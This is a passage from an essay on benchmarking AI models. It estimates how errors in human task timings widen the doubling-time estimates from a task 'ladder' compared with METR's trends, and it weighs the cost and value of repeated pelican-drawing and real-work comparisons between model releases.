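This happens to match some of METR's estimates, which could make it seem more trustworthy than it is. It relies on two task lengths, and someone who has done each task once, or only guessed, doesn't know either of them well. Suppose each length could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which is about the error METR found in individual timings. A factor of three is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 doublings. If the two errors are independent, they combine to

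√(1.58² + 1.58²) ≈ 2.24 doublings

The true number of doublings could then be anywhere from 0.76 to 5.24, which puts the doubling time between about 2 and 16 months. Over a year, models could improve by anything from less than a factor of two to about 40-fold.

The worst-case range is wider still. If the "one-hour" task really takes 20 minutes and the "eight-hour" task takes 24 hours, the doubling time is 1.9 months. If the first really takes three hours and the second takes two hours 40 minutes, the second is slightly shorter and the results show no growth. An error that lengthens both tasks by the same factor still cancels out, as it does in METR's trend.

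A longer ladder or more tasks would narrow the range considerably, as long as the errors remain independent.

| Tasks | Period | Number of doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1 hour, one of 8 hours | 1 year | 3 ± 2.24 | 2.3 to 15.8 months |
| One of 1 hour, one of 64 hours | 2 years | 6 ± 2.24 | 2.9 to 6.4 months |
| Nine of 1 hour, nine of 8 hours | 1 year | 3 ± 0.75 | 3.2 to 5.3 months |

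In the last row, each group counts as solved when models pass about half of its nine tasks. Averaging nine independent errors makes the combined error a third as large as the error on a single task. The same averaging helps explain why ErnestScribbler found METR's doubling time so stable, even though the individual horizons were not.

These ranges account only for errors in the human times. The true ranges are wider because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. Adding two-hour and four-hour tasks could reveal some of these differences. If models solve the four-hour task before the two-hour one, length is a poor guide to the difficulty of at least one of them.

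Testers should also record the attempts of people who give up. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised METR's horizons by 28% to 47%. People who finish a task tend to be good at it, so their times alone make the task look shorter than it would be for most people.

### What the extra effort costs

For drawings, the protocol requires little money but some time. Running a pelican prompt and four related prompts five times each on a new model and an old one produces 50 drawings per release. At about 8 cents each, the average in Castillo's experiment, they would cost $4. Grading them at a minute each takes 50 minutes, and writing the criteria and a script to collect the drawings might take an afternoon the first time.

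The ladder is much more expensive because people have to do the tasks. Timing nine one-hour tasks and nine eight-hour tasks once each takes 81 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate METR used for work on NanoGPT, that costs about $12,000, not including the cost of running the models. An experiment like METR's pilot costs $1,200 per participant at the same rate, plus the cost of the AI and the computers. For estimating the general rate of progress, reading METR's or Epoch AI's estimates is usually better than building a ladder.

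Whether a careful comparison is worthwhile depends on the consequences of choosing the wrong model. Suppose picking the worse of two models wastes five minutes of a person's time each week, and new models make the choice obsolete after nine weeks. The wrong choice then wastes 45 minutes, less time than it takes to grade the 50 drawings. For a company with 200 such people, it wastes 150 hours, which easily justifies a day of testing. The company should test the models on its own work, though, as Hong did at Epoch AI, because even a very careful comparison of pelican drawings would mostly measure how well the models draw pelicans.

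A single run is enough for many other purposes. Someone making a birthday card can look at the picture and try again if it is bad. People who enjoy seeing how each new model draws a pelican, or who want ideas about what to test properly, don't need a control group. If five runs on real work don't show a clear difference between two models, the user can often take the cheaper one. But five runs will usually miss a rare, serious mistake. A model that deletes a customer's records once in 200 runs has about a 98% chance of completing five runs without doing so.
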